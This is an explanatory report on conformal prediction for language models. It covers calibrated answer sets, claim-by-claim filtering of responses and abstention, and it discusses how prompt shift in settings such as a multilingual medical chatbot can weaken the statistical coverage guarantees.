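# Conformal answer sets, claim filtering and abstention in language models when prompts change

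## What does a conformal guarantee promise about a model's answers?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an error rate to a model's output. It returns a set of candidate answers instead of one, and the set contains the correct answer with a probability that the user picks in advance, such as 90%. This guarantee holds for any model and for a finite amount of data. It requires one assumption, roughly that the cases used to tune the method and later cases behave like cards from one shuffled deck. Papadopoulos and colleagues described the commonly used version, split conformal prediction, in 2002. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* and examined what happens when the questions come from a different subject than those used for tuning.

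The assumption is hard to meet in medical advice. Suppose a developer builds a question-answering service on a language model, tunes it on English medical exam questions with known answers, and opens it to the public. *SIM-UT* (2026), an evaluation framework for medical triage chatbots, describes a hearing-health service on WhatsApp in South Africa that preschool teachers, parents and community health workers used in isiZulu, English and Afrikaans. Users of such services also make requests outside the service's scope and bring up misinformation from social media. Patients often describe symptoms in everyday words, as *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for healthcare models, points out, while exam questions use clinical terms. The developer can still advertise "90%", but what that figure means for these users depends on how the developer arrived at it.

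### From exam questions to an answer set

The developer starts with a calibration set of labelled prompts held out from training. Each candidate answer gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the answer fits the model's output poorly. For multiple-choice questions, a common score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to an option. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a three-step procedure that uses this score.

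1. For each of the n calibration questions, compute the score of the correct option. If the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30; if it gave 0.02, the score is 0.98.
2. Choose the allowed error rate α, which makes the target level 1 − α. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
3. For a new question, compute 1 − p for every option and return all options whose score is at or below the threshold. These options form the answer set, and their number is the set size.

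With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the rank is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, an option enters the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15. This threshold is the same for every question, so the size of the set depends on how the model spreads its probability over the options. A question whose four options get 0.52, 0.27, 0.14 and 0.07 has a set of two. A question with 0.93 on one option has a set of one, and a question with 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 has a set of four.

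When the calibration set is too small, the guarantee still holds, but only because every answer set contains every option. With eight calibration questions and a 90% target, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the threshold becomes infinite and no option is excluded. A finite threshold at a 90% target requires at least nine questions.

### Why the threshold works

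The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they depend on one another, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

The answer set for a new question contains the correct option exactly when that option's score, which is not yet known, is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. Equivalently, the new score must rank among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. Under exchangeability, and with no ties, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the probability that the set contains the correct option is 90/100. For n calibration scores, this probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least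 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise the probability. The formula uses n+1 because the new score is ranked together with the n calibration scores.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, ran the procedure on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Arabic-centred Jais-adapted-7B-chat. Qwen was badly overconfident. It gave one option a probability above 99% on 69% of the English questions, but got only 66% of those right. Its coverage (the share of prompts whose answer set contains a correct answer) was still 90.5%, against a target of 90%.

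A weaker model produces larger answer sets rather than lower coverage. Qwen's English sets held 2.5 of the four options on average. Jais's Arabic sets held 89% of the options, when sets picked at random would need 90% to reach the same coverage. A service could therefore meet its guarantee without giving most users any useful information.

Average coverage in that study came within 0.6 points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target level and type of probability. Mariya randomly split each benchmark into calibration and test questions, which makes the two parts exchangeable by construction. The result is therefore less reassuring for a public service than it sounds, because it only confirms that the arithmetic works on real model outputs when the exchangeability assumption is true.

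### An average over prompts

The promised 90% is an average over all the prompts that might arrive, so it can hide consistent failure for some groups. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, group A makes up 90% of the population and its answer sets always contain the correct answer, while group B makes up the other 10% and its sets never do. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised, but group B gets no benefit from it. A guarantee for each individual prompt would rule this out, but no method can provide one in general without further assumptions.

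The problem is milder in real data. In the English exam questions, coverage for Qwen ranged from 81% to 96% by subject, with microbiology lowest at 81.2%. Some of that gap is probably luck, because microbiology had only 74 questions, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 points from chance alone, and it was the worst of many subjects. Differences by set size matter more in practice. One-option sets were correct only 84% to 87% of the time in English and 71% to 78% in Arabic, depending on whether Mariya first rescaled the probabilities. Sets with every option are always correct, so they raise the average. A patient who receives a single answer from a "90%" service should therefore not assume that answer has a 90% chance of being correct.

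### An average over calibration sets

The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, but a real service has only one. Once its threshold is set, its coverage is the unknown share of future correct answers that score at or below that threshold. In its derivation, *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes this share as varying from one calibration draw to the next but fixed after calibration.

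If the scores have no ties, the true coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. This is because the percentiles of the 99 calibration scores among all possible scores are then uniform draws between 0 and 1, and coverage equals the 90th smallest of them. In general, the k-th smallest of n uniform draws follows Beta(k, n+1−k). The mean here is 0.90, and the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), or 0.09/101, which gives a standard deviation of about three percentage points. About two calibration sets in three will therefore yield a true coverage between 87% and 93%, and slightly under half will yield less than 90%.

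This result needs slightly stronger assumptions than the rank argument. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for independent draws from one distribution. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, obtains the same law for the long-run share of covered cases in an infinite exchangeable sequence. Marques also calculates how much calibration data is needed for a given precision. With a 90% target, 128 calibration cases are enough for long-run coverage to be within five percentage points of the target with 95% probability, while getting within one point requires 3,448.

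Measured coverage also varies because researchers test on a limited number of prompts. The table gives the standard deviation of measured coverage, in percentage points, for one calibration set and one test set at a 90% target. The values come from Angelopoulos and Bates's formula.

| Calibration cases | 100 test prompts | 1,000 test prompts | Unlimited test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
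| 500 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

A measured coverage of 87% is therefore unremarkable after calibration on 99 cases. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test prompts, the same coverage is more than two standard deviations below the target, and a change in the prompts becomes a plausible cause. Coverage averaged over many random splits varies much less than coverage on a single split. Mariya's average for Qwen in English was 90.5%, while the bootstrap interval for a single split, which shows the spread over resampled data, ran from 86.0% to 93.5%.

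### Three kinds of output

Answer sets are one of three outputs that a calibrated threshold can control.

- An answer set holds several candidates; for open questions, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) states the guarantee as a set with at least one acceptable answer in it.
- A filtered response is what remains after claim filtering, which splits a text into claims and deletes those whose confidence falls below a threshold; its yardstick is empirical factuality, the share of filtered responses in which every remaining claim is true, with an empty response counting as true.
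- A system that can abstain gives its single answer when its confidence clears the threshold and declines the question otherwise.

### What can change between calibration and use

Prompt shift is any difference between the calibration prompts and the prompts the model receives in use. It can break exchangeability in several ways, which should be distinguished because they have different observable effects.

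Covariate shift is a change in the mix of prompts while each prompt keeps its correct answer and the model handles it as before. In the example of the two groups above, coverage falls from 90% to 50% if group B grows from 10% to 50% of users. The density ratio is how much more common a kind of prompt is in use than in the calibration set. A developer who knows it can weight each calibration case to match and recover the guarantee. Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted cases that the weighted set is equivalent to. The mix of correct answers can also change. Option A was correct for 34% of Mariya's English questions and 24% of the Arabic ones, which matters for a model that favours certain letters.

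A different problem arises when the correct answer, or the model's reliability, changes for prompts that look the same. A new treatment guideline can make last year's correct option wrong, and questions about a familiar disease may depend on local practice that the model has rarely encountered. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) address the situation most developers face, with labelled calibration prompts and unlabelled new ones. They note that density-ratio weighting guarantees coverage only if the relation between prompts and correct answers is the same for both sets. The developer cannot check that condition without labels for the new prompts.

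Rewording a question, changing the prompt template or updating the model can also change the model's scores, even when the underlying question stays the same. Jais often put its probability on the Arabic spelling of an option letter, so Mariya compared two ways of reading its answers, one counting only Latin letters and the other adding the Arabic letters. The choice changed the predicted option for 1,746 of the 4,927 Arabic questions (35%), while accuracy barely changed (29.7% and 30.8%). A threshold computed under one reading has no guarantee under the other, so steady accuracy is weak evidence of steady coverage. *CLINIC* reports that medical models performed stably when exam questions were in lay language, but this doesn't show whether an old threshold is still valid.

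In practice, these changes occur together. The English and Arabic exams differ in language, subject, level and number of options, so Mariya does not attribute the differences in results to language. Mariya also calibrated each language on its own questions, so the study does not measure how a threshold set on English exams would perform for Arabic speakers.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

Research on abstention uses "coverage" for the share of questions that a system answers. Mariya's paper uses the word in both senses. Its conformal results use it as defined above, while its "risk-coverage curve" plots errors against the share of questions answered. When Qwen answered only the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. In abstention research, this is a coverage of 0.2 at a risk of 0.098. From here on, this report describes such a result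 as an answer rate of 20%, an abstention rate of 80% and an error rate of 9.8% among answered questions, and uses "coverage" only for answer sets that contain a correct answer.

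## How is a guaranteed set of free-text answers built?

The multiple-choice procedure needs a list of options to score, and a free-text question has none. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a model can produce about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token strings, which is too many to score. A correct answer can also be worded in many ways. "High blood pressure" and "hypertension" name the same condition, but a model may give them very different probabilities, so the calibration step has no single score to record for the correct answer.

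Unlike the whole answer, the next token comes from a finite list, and some researchers calibrate at that level. Many systems pick each token by nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a cut-off such as 0.9. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) ran OPT models on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and computed the cut-off at which the set would contain the true next word 90% of the time. It was above 0.9, so the models were overconfident. The words of a sentence are not exchangeable, so *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) gave more weight to calibration positions where the model's internal state resembled the current one. With a small German-to-English translation model, the method's sets held about 17% of the vocabulary and contained the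 reference token about 83% of the time.

These token sets are different from an answer set. If each of 20 steps succeeded independently with probability 0.9, all 20 would succeed only 12% of the time. A plausible next word can also lead to a false answer.

### Deciding what counts as correct

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) handles whole answers by replacing the list of options with samples from the model. Their guarantee is that the answer set contains at least one acceptable answer. An admission function outputs 1 if an answer is acceptable and 0 if it is not, usually after comparing the answer with a human reference. Each of the paper's three tasks had its own model and admission function.

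| Task | Model | An answer is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | Image encoder with GPT-2 small | CheXbert, a labelling model, finds the same 14 labels in it as in the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, is at least 0.35 against human summaries |
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | it matches a reference answer exactly, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation |

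Such rules can accept wrong answers and reject acceptable ones. CheXbert's labels do not separate left from right, so one generated report passed although it placed scarring in the wrong lung. In a news example, the nineteenth sample passed but the sixteenth did not, although both reported that part of a boat found off Oregon might come from the 2011 Japanese tsunami and that biologists saw little environmental threat.

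Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the rule used in calibration is too strict. If every answer the rule accepts is truly acceptable, real coverage is at least as high as measured coverage, though the answer sets are larger. If the rule is too lenient, the guarantee is only that the set contains an answer the rule accepts, which could be the report with the wrong lung.

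### Sampling, rejecting and stopping

The algorithm builds the answer set one sample at a time, with three thresholds.

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality score is too low. Quach and colleagues used the probability that the model gives to the response, adjusted for length.
3. Reject it if it is too similar to a response already in the set. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L.
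4. Otherwise add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set. Stop if this score reaches its threshold.
5. If it does not, go back to the first step, up to a fixed limit of 20 samples.

They compared several confidence scores for the set. "First-K" counts the samples, "Max" takes the best quality score in the set, and "Sum" adds up the quality scores.

One of their X-ray examples shows how the Sum rule works. The first two reports had quality scores of 1.5 and 2.0, and the stopping threshold was 28.2, all in units of 0.00001. The third report scored 536, which took the total past the threshold and ended the sampling. It was also the first acceptable report, though it was the one with the wrong lung. For a second X-ray, the total passed the threshold after five reports, none of them acceptable. The guarantee allows such failures if they are rare enough.

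If each sample were correct with a known probability p, independently of the others, the developer would not need a confidence score. The chance that all k samples are wrong is (1 − p)^k, so an allowed error of 10% with p = 0.3 requires seven samples. In practice p is unknown and differs between prompts, so the thresholds need calibration.

### Choosing three thresholds at once

To set one threshold, the developer can sort the calibration scores and pick the one at the required rank. This doesn't work for three thresholds because their combinations have no single order. Quach and colleagues therefore used Learn then Test, a framework that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2021. It treats choosing the thresholds as a series of statistical tests.

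The developer first lists a finite number of threshold combinations. For each one, the developer tests the hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds the allowed rate, ε. This involves running the algorithm with that combination on n calibration prompts and counting the prompts whose set contains no acceptable answer. The p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability ε is at most that count. Suppose n = 100 and ε = 0.10. If the true error rate were above 10%, four or fewer failures would occur less than 2.4% of the time, so a combination with four failures passes a test at the 5% level. A combination with five failures has a p-value of 5.8% and does not pass.

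Testing many combinations gives bad ones more chances to pass by luck. Among 1,000 bad combinations, up to 50 could pass a 5% test this way. To avoid this, Quach and colleagues split the calibration set in two. They use one part to find promising combinations and rank them from most to least likely to pass. They then test the combinations in that order on the other part and stop at the first one that fails. A bad combination can pass only if the first bad one on the list does, so the probability that any bad combination passes is at most δ, the level of each test, however long the list is.

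The algorithm picks the passing combination that best balances small sets and few wasted samples. If none passed, it returns no answer set for any prompt.

The resulting guarantee has two levels:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the true coverage on new prompts once the thresholds are set. The outer probability is over random draws of the calibration set. With ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets lead to a true coverage of 90% or more, or to no answer sets at all. Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. Learn then Test gives the stronger guarantee but allows fewer misses during calibration, four among 100 prompts compared with nine among 99 for the split method at 90%. The gap narrows with more data, and at 1,000 prompts Learn then Test allows a failure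 rate of about 8%.

The 2023 experiments used a δ of 0.05 and about 2,200 to 4,700 calibration prompts per task. Over 100 random splits, the average share of failed sets stayed at or below ε at every level tested. On trivia questions, the Max and Sum rules produced sets less than half the size of First-K's, averaged over the achievable levels. On the two tasks with longer outputs, First-K's sets were about as small, though it wasted more samples than Max. All three models are several generations old, so the set sizes are mainly of historical interest, but the algorithm and its proof do not depend on the model.

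### When no sample is correct

An answer set can only contain responses that the model has produced. If all 20 samples for a prompt are wrong, no choice of thresholds can put a correct answer in the set.

Suppose that for 12% of prompts, none of the sampled answers is correct. Then even a system that returned every sample would cover only 880 of 1,000 questions, so a 90% target is impossible. An 85% target is possible only if the thresholds discard every correct answer for at most 30 of those 880 questions.

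Free text differs most from multiple choice in this respect. An infinite threshold includes every multiple-choice option, and therefore the correct one, but with free text it includes only the sampled answers, which may all be wrong. Some methods avoid this problem by assuming that at least one sample is correct. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) points out that ConU, a method from 2024, requires a correct candidate for every calibration question and assumes one for every new question. In the example above, covering 90% of the 880 answerable questions would mean covering only 79.2% of all questions.

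In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. GPT-4o-mini produced a correct answer within 25 samples for about 85% of problems, so no method could get its error below about 15% without declining some problems. Conformal Language Modeling returned no sets until the allowed error reached 20%, and it returned them in every trial only once the allowed error reached 25%. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute the gap above 15% to the method's rejection rules, which sometimes discard correct answers. The safety margin in the binomial test probably adds to the gap.

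Their own method declines individual prompts instead of the whole task. It predicts how many samples a prompt will need, using features such as the model's internal activations, and then adds a conformal correction to that number. If the estimated chance of success per sample is 0.3 and the allowed error is 10%, the starting point is the seven samples computed earlier. If the chance is 0.05, the formula gives 45, which exceeds the limit of 25, so the system declines unless the estimate changes. At an allowed error of about 10%, at least 45% of prompts on MATH and two other benchmarks still received a set containing a correct answer. The formal guarantee counts a declined prompt as a success because the set is then taken to include every possible text, even though the user receives no answer.

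### Measuring what is achievable

Two papers from 2026 measure sampling failure in a way that lets the developer compute it before offering a guarantee. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) call their measure the minimum achievable risk level in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*. To compute it, the developer draws K samples for each of n calibration prompts, counts the prompts with no acceptable sample, and divides that count by n + 1. If 60 of 500 prompts have no acceptable sample, the level is 60/501, or 12.0%.

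The second step sets a confidence threshold for individual answers. It picks the strictest threshold for which the number of calibration misses plus one, divided by n + 1, is at most α. Li and colleagues state the guarantee for every α at or above the minimum level, but the added one means their rule requires a slightly larger α. In the example, no threshold satisfies the rule when α is below 61/501, so the highest coverage it can guarantee is 87.8%. The difference is negligible with 500 prompts but a full percentage point with 99. Sampling error is a bigger concern, since a failure rate of 12% measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

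They tested this on 4,000 questions from each of six datasets, including two sets of medical exam questions converted to free text, with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 20 samples per question. Coverage usually missed its target below the minimum level and was close to the target or higher above it. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum level, with diminishing returns, and a stricter admission function raised it. Their admission function was a sentence-similarity score with a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7. A medical answer can closely resemble the reference but name the wrong drug, so the true minimum may be higher than the measured one.

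Azizi describes the same limit as an upper limit on coverage and calls it the matchability ceiling. A question is matchable if a fixed matching rule finds the reference answer among the sampled answers. Every covered question must be matchable, so coverage cannot exceed the share of matchable questions, whatever the target level. Azizi's system rephrases each question five times, draws ten answers to each version, groups the 50 answers by meaning and returns a set of groups. The table shows the system's coverage at a 90% target.

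| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ (search queries) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| AmbigInst (partly ambiguous instructions) | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA (hard short facts) | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

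Only two of the 18 combinations reached the target. Each figure comes from 60 to 150 test questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little. In 16 of the 18 combinations, coverage equalled the share of matchable questions, which means the thresholds were discarding almost nothing. In a related test with 30 combinations, 97.7% of the sets contained every group of sampled answers.

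Small sets did not reliably contain the reference answer either. Gemma's sets on SimpleQA averaged 1.66 groups and contained the reference answer for about one question in five.

Going from 5 to 50 answers per question raised the share of matchable questions by only 3.0 to 13.8 points in the 26 combinations that started below 90%, and most of the gain came early. A larger model also helped. Qwen3-32B reached 66.0% over all six datasets, compared with 61.1% for Qwen3-8B. These are small and mid-sized open-weight models, and the strongest current models would presumably have higher ceilings. The argument also applies to them, but the developer would have to measure the ceiling again.

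That measurement depends heavily on the matching rule. Azizi replaced the model that compares the meanings of answers and kept the answers unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, the share of matchable TriviaQA questions rose from 78.0% to 93.7% with one replacement and to 100% with another, but the second replacement had merged answers with different meanings. Measured coverage also rose, reaching 100% with the second replacement. Azizi also had a language model re-examine 4,118 cases that the original rule had left unmatched. It found 168 matches, and a second model agreed with only 73 of them. Nobody checked the matches that the original rule had accepted, so the ceilings in the table could be too high.

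The two papers lead to different guarantees. Li and colleagues would have the developer choose a target above the minimum risk level and apply it to all prompts. Azizi also trains a classifier to predict from the question alone whether it is matchable, and calibrates on the questions the classifier selects. If a share ρ of the selected questions is unmatchable, coverage among the selected questions lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. In one audit ρ averaged 26.5%, which at a 90% target gives a range of 63.5% to 73.5%. Selecting questions raises coverage, but with a classifier of this quality, coverage stays well below the target.

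### What the calibration prompts determine

Quach and colleagues assume that calibration prompts and later prompts are independent draws from one distribution. They explicitly exclude prompt shift and conversations in which one prompt depends on the last. A health service on WhatsApp is likely to have both, and four parts of the method can then fail.

Sampling limits coverage most directly. A developer may find that 20 samples contain a correct answer for 95% of English exam questions. If they contain one for only 70% of isiZulu questions, coverage on those questions cannot exceed 70%, and the developer cannot detect this from the minimum risk level computed on the English questions.

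Quality scores are sensitive to wording because they are based on the probability of a particular string. In the two X-ray examples above, the scores of sampled reports ranged from about 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻³ within one task. If everyday language lowers the probabilities of all answers, a fixed quality threshold can reject correct ones. If the model is confidently wrong on a new topic, the set's confidence passes its threshold and sampling stops too soon. Calibration can also remove a rule, as it did for the news summaries, where the selected combination had no quality threshold.

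A less obvious weakness of the duplicate rule is that it can discard a correct answer that differs from an earlier one by a single word. "Put two drops in the left ear twice a day" and the same instruction for the right ear share nine of their ten words, a similarity of 0.9. The calibrated limit for news summaries was 0.87, so a system with that limit would discard the second instruction even if it was the correct one. This hardly matters for summaries, because a single changed word seldom decides whether a summary is acceptable, so the calibration data would give no reason to set a higher limit.

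The admission function needs reference answers, so it does not run once the service is open, but its mistakes during calibration remain in the thresholds. A rule that is strict on exam answers may be lenient on longer advice, where a response can share most of its words with the reference yet omit an important warning. The proof that the guarantee holds under a strict rule applies only if the rule is strict on the prompts users send.

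## How are doubtful claims removed and doubtful questions declined?

Answer sets suit short answers. A health service that replies in paragraphs cannot usefully show a parent several versions of the same advice. Because a long response is often partly right, claim filtering deletes the least certain claims and returns the rest. When the whole answer is doubtful, the system can decline the question instead.

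### Filtering a response claim by claim

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the standard filtering method, which has five steps.

1. A language model splits the response into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. In their main experiments, the system samples five more responses to the same prompt and counts how many of them contain the claim.
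3. For each calibration response, people label every claim as true or false. The response's own threshold is the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
4. The developer sorts these n thresholds and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the common threshold.
5. For a new response, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the common threshold, and a language model merges the remaining claims into a text.

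An invented response about swimmer's ear shows the arithmetic. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swimmer's ear is an infection of the outer ear canal. | 0.96 | True |
| 2. Water left in the ear after swimming can lead to it. | 0.90 | True |
| 3. Doctors usually treat it with ear drops. | 0.81 | True |
| 4. The usual cause is a virus. | 0.62 | False |
| 5. People with diabetes should see a doctor promptly. | 0.45 | True |

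This response's threshold is 0.62, the score of its only false claim. Suppose the developer has nine labelled responses, including this one, with thresholds of 0, 0, 0.35, 0.41, 0.50, 0.58, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.88. The zeros belong to responses without false claims. For an 80% target, the rank is (9 + 1) × 0.80 = 8, so the common threshold is the eighth-lowest value, 0.71.

If a user's question later produces a response with the same claims and scores, the system keeps claims 1 to 3 and deletes the other two. The remaining claims are all true, but the system has deleted the warning about diabetes because few of the resampled responses mentioned it. The guarantee applies only to false claims that remain, so it does not protect against such omissions. At a 90% target, the threshold would be 0.88 and the system would keep only the first two claims.

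The proof uses the same rank argument as for answer sets. Under exchangeability, the new response's own threshold is at or below the common threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and when it is, the filter removes every false claim. The system can always satisfy the guarantee by deleting everything, since an empty response counts as true.

Mohri and Hashimoto also show that filtering is a form of set prediction. A statement stands for the set of all statements that imply it. For example, "use the drops daily" stands for every instruction that implies daily use, such as "use two drops in the left ear daily". Deleting claims makes the text less specific and this set larger. The set contains the full correct answer exactly when the remaining text is true.

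They tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three sources: biographies, questions typed into Google, and competition mathematics. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Filtering raised the share of biographies free of false claims from less than a third to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. For the Google questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised empirical factuality by about 15 percentage points, from 78%. For mathematics, a similar gain from 75% required deleting only about 10% of the claims.

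Average factuality over 1,000 random splits was very close to the target. Factuality on individual splits had a standard deviation of about nine points, which is unsurprising with 25 prompts for calibration and 25 for testing.

The merging step is a weak point because the proof assumes that merging neither adds nor drops a claim. If the model joins two true claims with a false "because", the guarantee doesn't cover the text the user reads. A filtered response can also mislead by omission. GPT-4 answered one prompt about "John Estes" with a list of four people of that name, and the filter left only the blues guitarist. Every remaining statement was true, but a reader wouldn't know that the name was ambiguous.

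### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

A single threshold can be too lenient for obscure topics and too strict for familiar ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this in 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. After standard filtering, the error rate varied with how often the person's Wikipedia page was viewed.

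One method replaces the common threshold with a function of the prompt and response. The developer chooses features, such as the medical topic or the source of the question, and fits a regression that predicts a high quantile of the responses' own thresholds. At a 90% target, the regression applies a penalty of 0.9 per unit when a response's threshold lies above the fitted value, where a false claim would get through, and 0.1 per unit when it lies below. Minimising the total penalty leaves about 10% of the thresholds above their fitted values. Because the new response's threshold is unknown, the regression includes the new response with a trial value and is refitted for different trial values. The cut-off is the largest trial value that does not exceed its own fitted value. A small random adjustment makes the guarantee exact.

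The guarantee applies to every function f in a class that the developer chooses before calibration:

E[ f(X) × (1{every remaining claim is true} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

Here X is the features, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for every prompt, the formula is the usual average guarantee. If f is 1 for medication questions and 0 for all others, the formula means that medication questions reach the target on their own.

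The same formula covers some prompt shifts. If f is never negative and is proportional to the density ratio, then by this formula factuality is still 1 − α for the new mix of prompts. The developer does not need to know which f in the class will apply.

In the earlier example of groups A and B, overall coverage fell when the group with lower coverage became more common. If the thresholds give 90% coverage in each group, overall coverage is 90% for any mix of the two groups.

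This protection has limits that matter for a public service. It covers a shift between clinical terms and everyday wording only if a feature distinguishes them. It does not cover topics absent from the calibration set, because no weight can make up for missing examples. The relation between a prompt, its response and the truth of the claims must also stay the same. Cherian and colleagues state that other kinds of shift need further research. Adding features covers more shifts but can reduce the number of claims left after filtering.

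They also let the target level vary. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked how often a shingles vaccine is required, standard filtering at 90% deleted almost all of its response. Their method kept nearly all of it and gave a 63% probability that what remained contained no false claims. The developer first uses a separate part of the labelled data to estimate, for each prompt, the highest level at which at least 70% of the claims are likely to be kept. The developer then calibrates on the remaining data, using a class that includes functions of the stated level. As a result, among responses labelled 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% are free of false claims. If the class contains only constants, the stated levels only have to be right on average. In a simulation with such a class, the stated level had no relation to the true one.

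On four sets of medical questions, the stated levels ranged from 50% to 85%. Cherian and colleagues also trained a better confidence score by combining four existing ones. At a fixed 90% level, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. The labels in this experiment are weak, because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written many of the reference answers. The confidence scores were less informative for the biographies, so the main experiments there allowed up to three false claims per response, a much weaker guarantee than allowing none.

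### Adapting without group labels

Choosing features by hand requires the developer to anticipate which prompts differ. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, use the text of the prompt instead. They turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compress it to 32 numbers. They then train a small neural network on one part of the calibration set to predict how high the filter's uncertainty threshold can be before a false claim gets through, and use another part to compute a single multiplier that corrects the predictions. If the network predicts thresholds of 0.50 and 0.30 for two prompts, and the multiplier is 0.9, the filter keeps claims with uncertainty up to 0.45 for the first prompt and 0.27 for the second.

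The average guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the multiplier comes from data the network was not trained on. Bad predictions only make factuality vary more across prompts.

They tested this on 300 responses in each of eight categories, including landmarks, inventions and artworks, with an 80% target. The table shows each category's factuality, averaged over 100 random splits, and the categories' average distance from 80%.

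| Method | Mistral 7B: lowest to highest category | Average distance from target | Gemma 3 12B: lowest to highest category | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all prompts | 73.3–85.6% | 3.60 points | 65.1–87.7% | 6.45 points |
| Prompt-adaptive | 79.0–81.5% | 0.87 | 77.7–81.4% | 0.85 |
| Cherian and colleagues, given the category | 80.5–82.4% | 1.63 | 81.2–82.8% | 2.12 |
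| Separate threshold per category | 79.7–80.8% | 0.33 | 79.3–81.0% | 0.50 |

Calibrating each category separately works best when the categories are known, and the adaptive method achieves most of that benefit without knowing them. These results are averages, and the adaptive method's factuality within a category typically varied by five to six points from split to split. Testing on about 90 prompts per category would alone cause about four points of variation, and calibration would account for roughly three to four. Every category also appeared in the calibration data, so the experiment measures uneven factuality among familiar topics and does not test new ones.

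At the 80% target, the common threshold and the adaptive method each deleted about 80% of the true claims and left an average of four or five claims per response. Mohri and Hashimoto kept around half of all claims in GPT-4's biographies at a similar level. Much of the difference is probably because the newer study used smaller models and took its confidence scores from token probabilities. Adapting the threshold changes which prompts lose claims, but only a better model or a better confidence score can greatly reduce the total loss.

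### Declining whole questions

A short answer may contain only one claim, so deleting it leaves nothing. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, directly calibrate the decision to decline. Their system takes the model's most likely answer, samples ten more at random and measures how many agree with it. In one version, the model compares the answer with each sample separately. In another, which takes less compute, the model judges all ten at once by giving a probability to each possible number of matches, and the score is the expected number. The system declines if agreement is below a threshold.

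To set the threshold, the developer counts the calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly at each possible value. The rule selects the lowest threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

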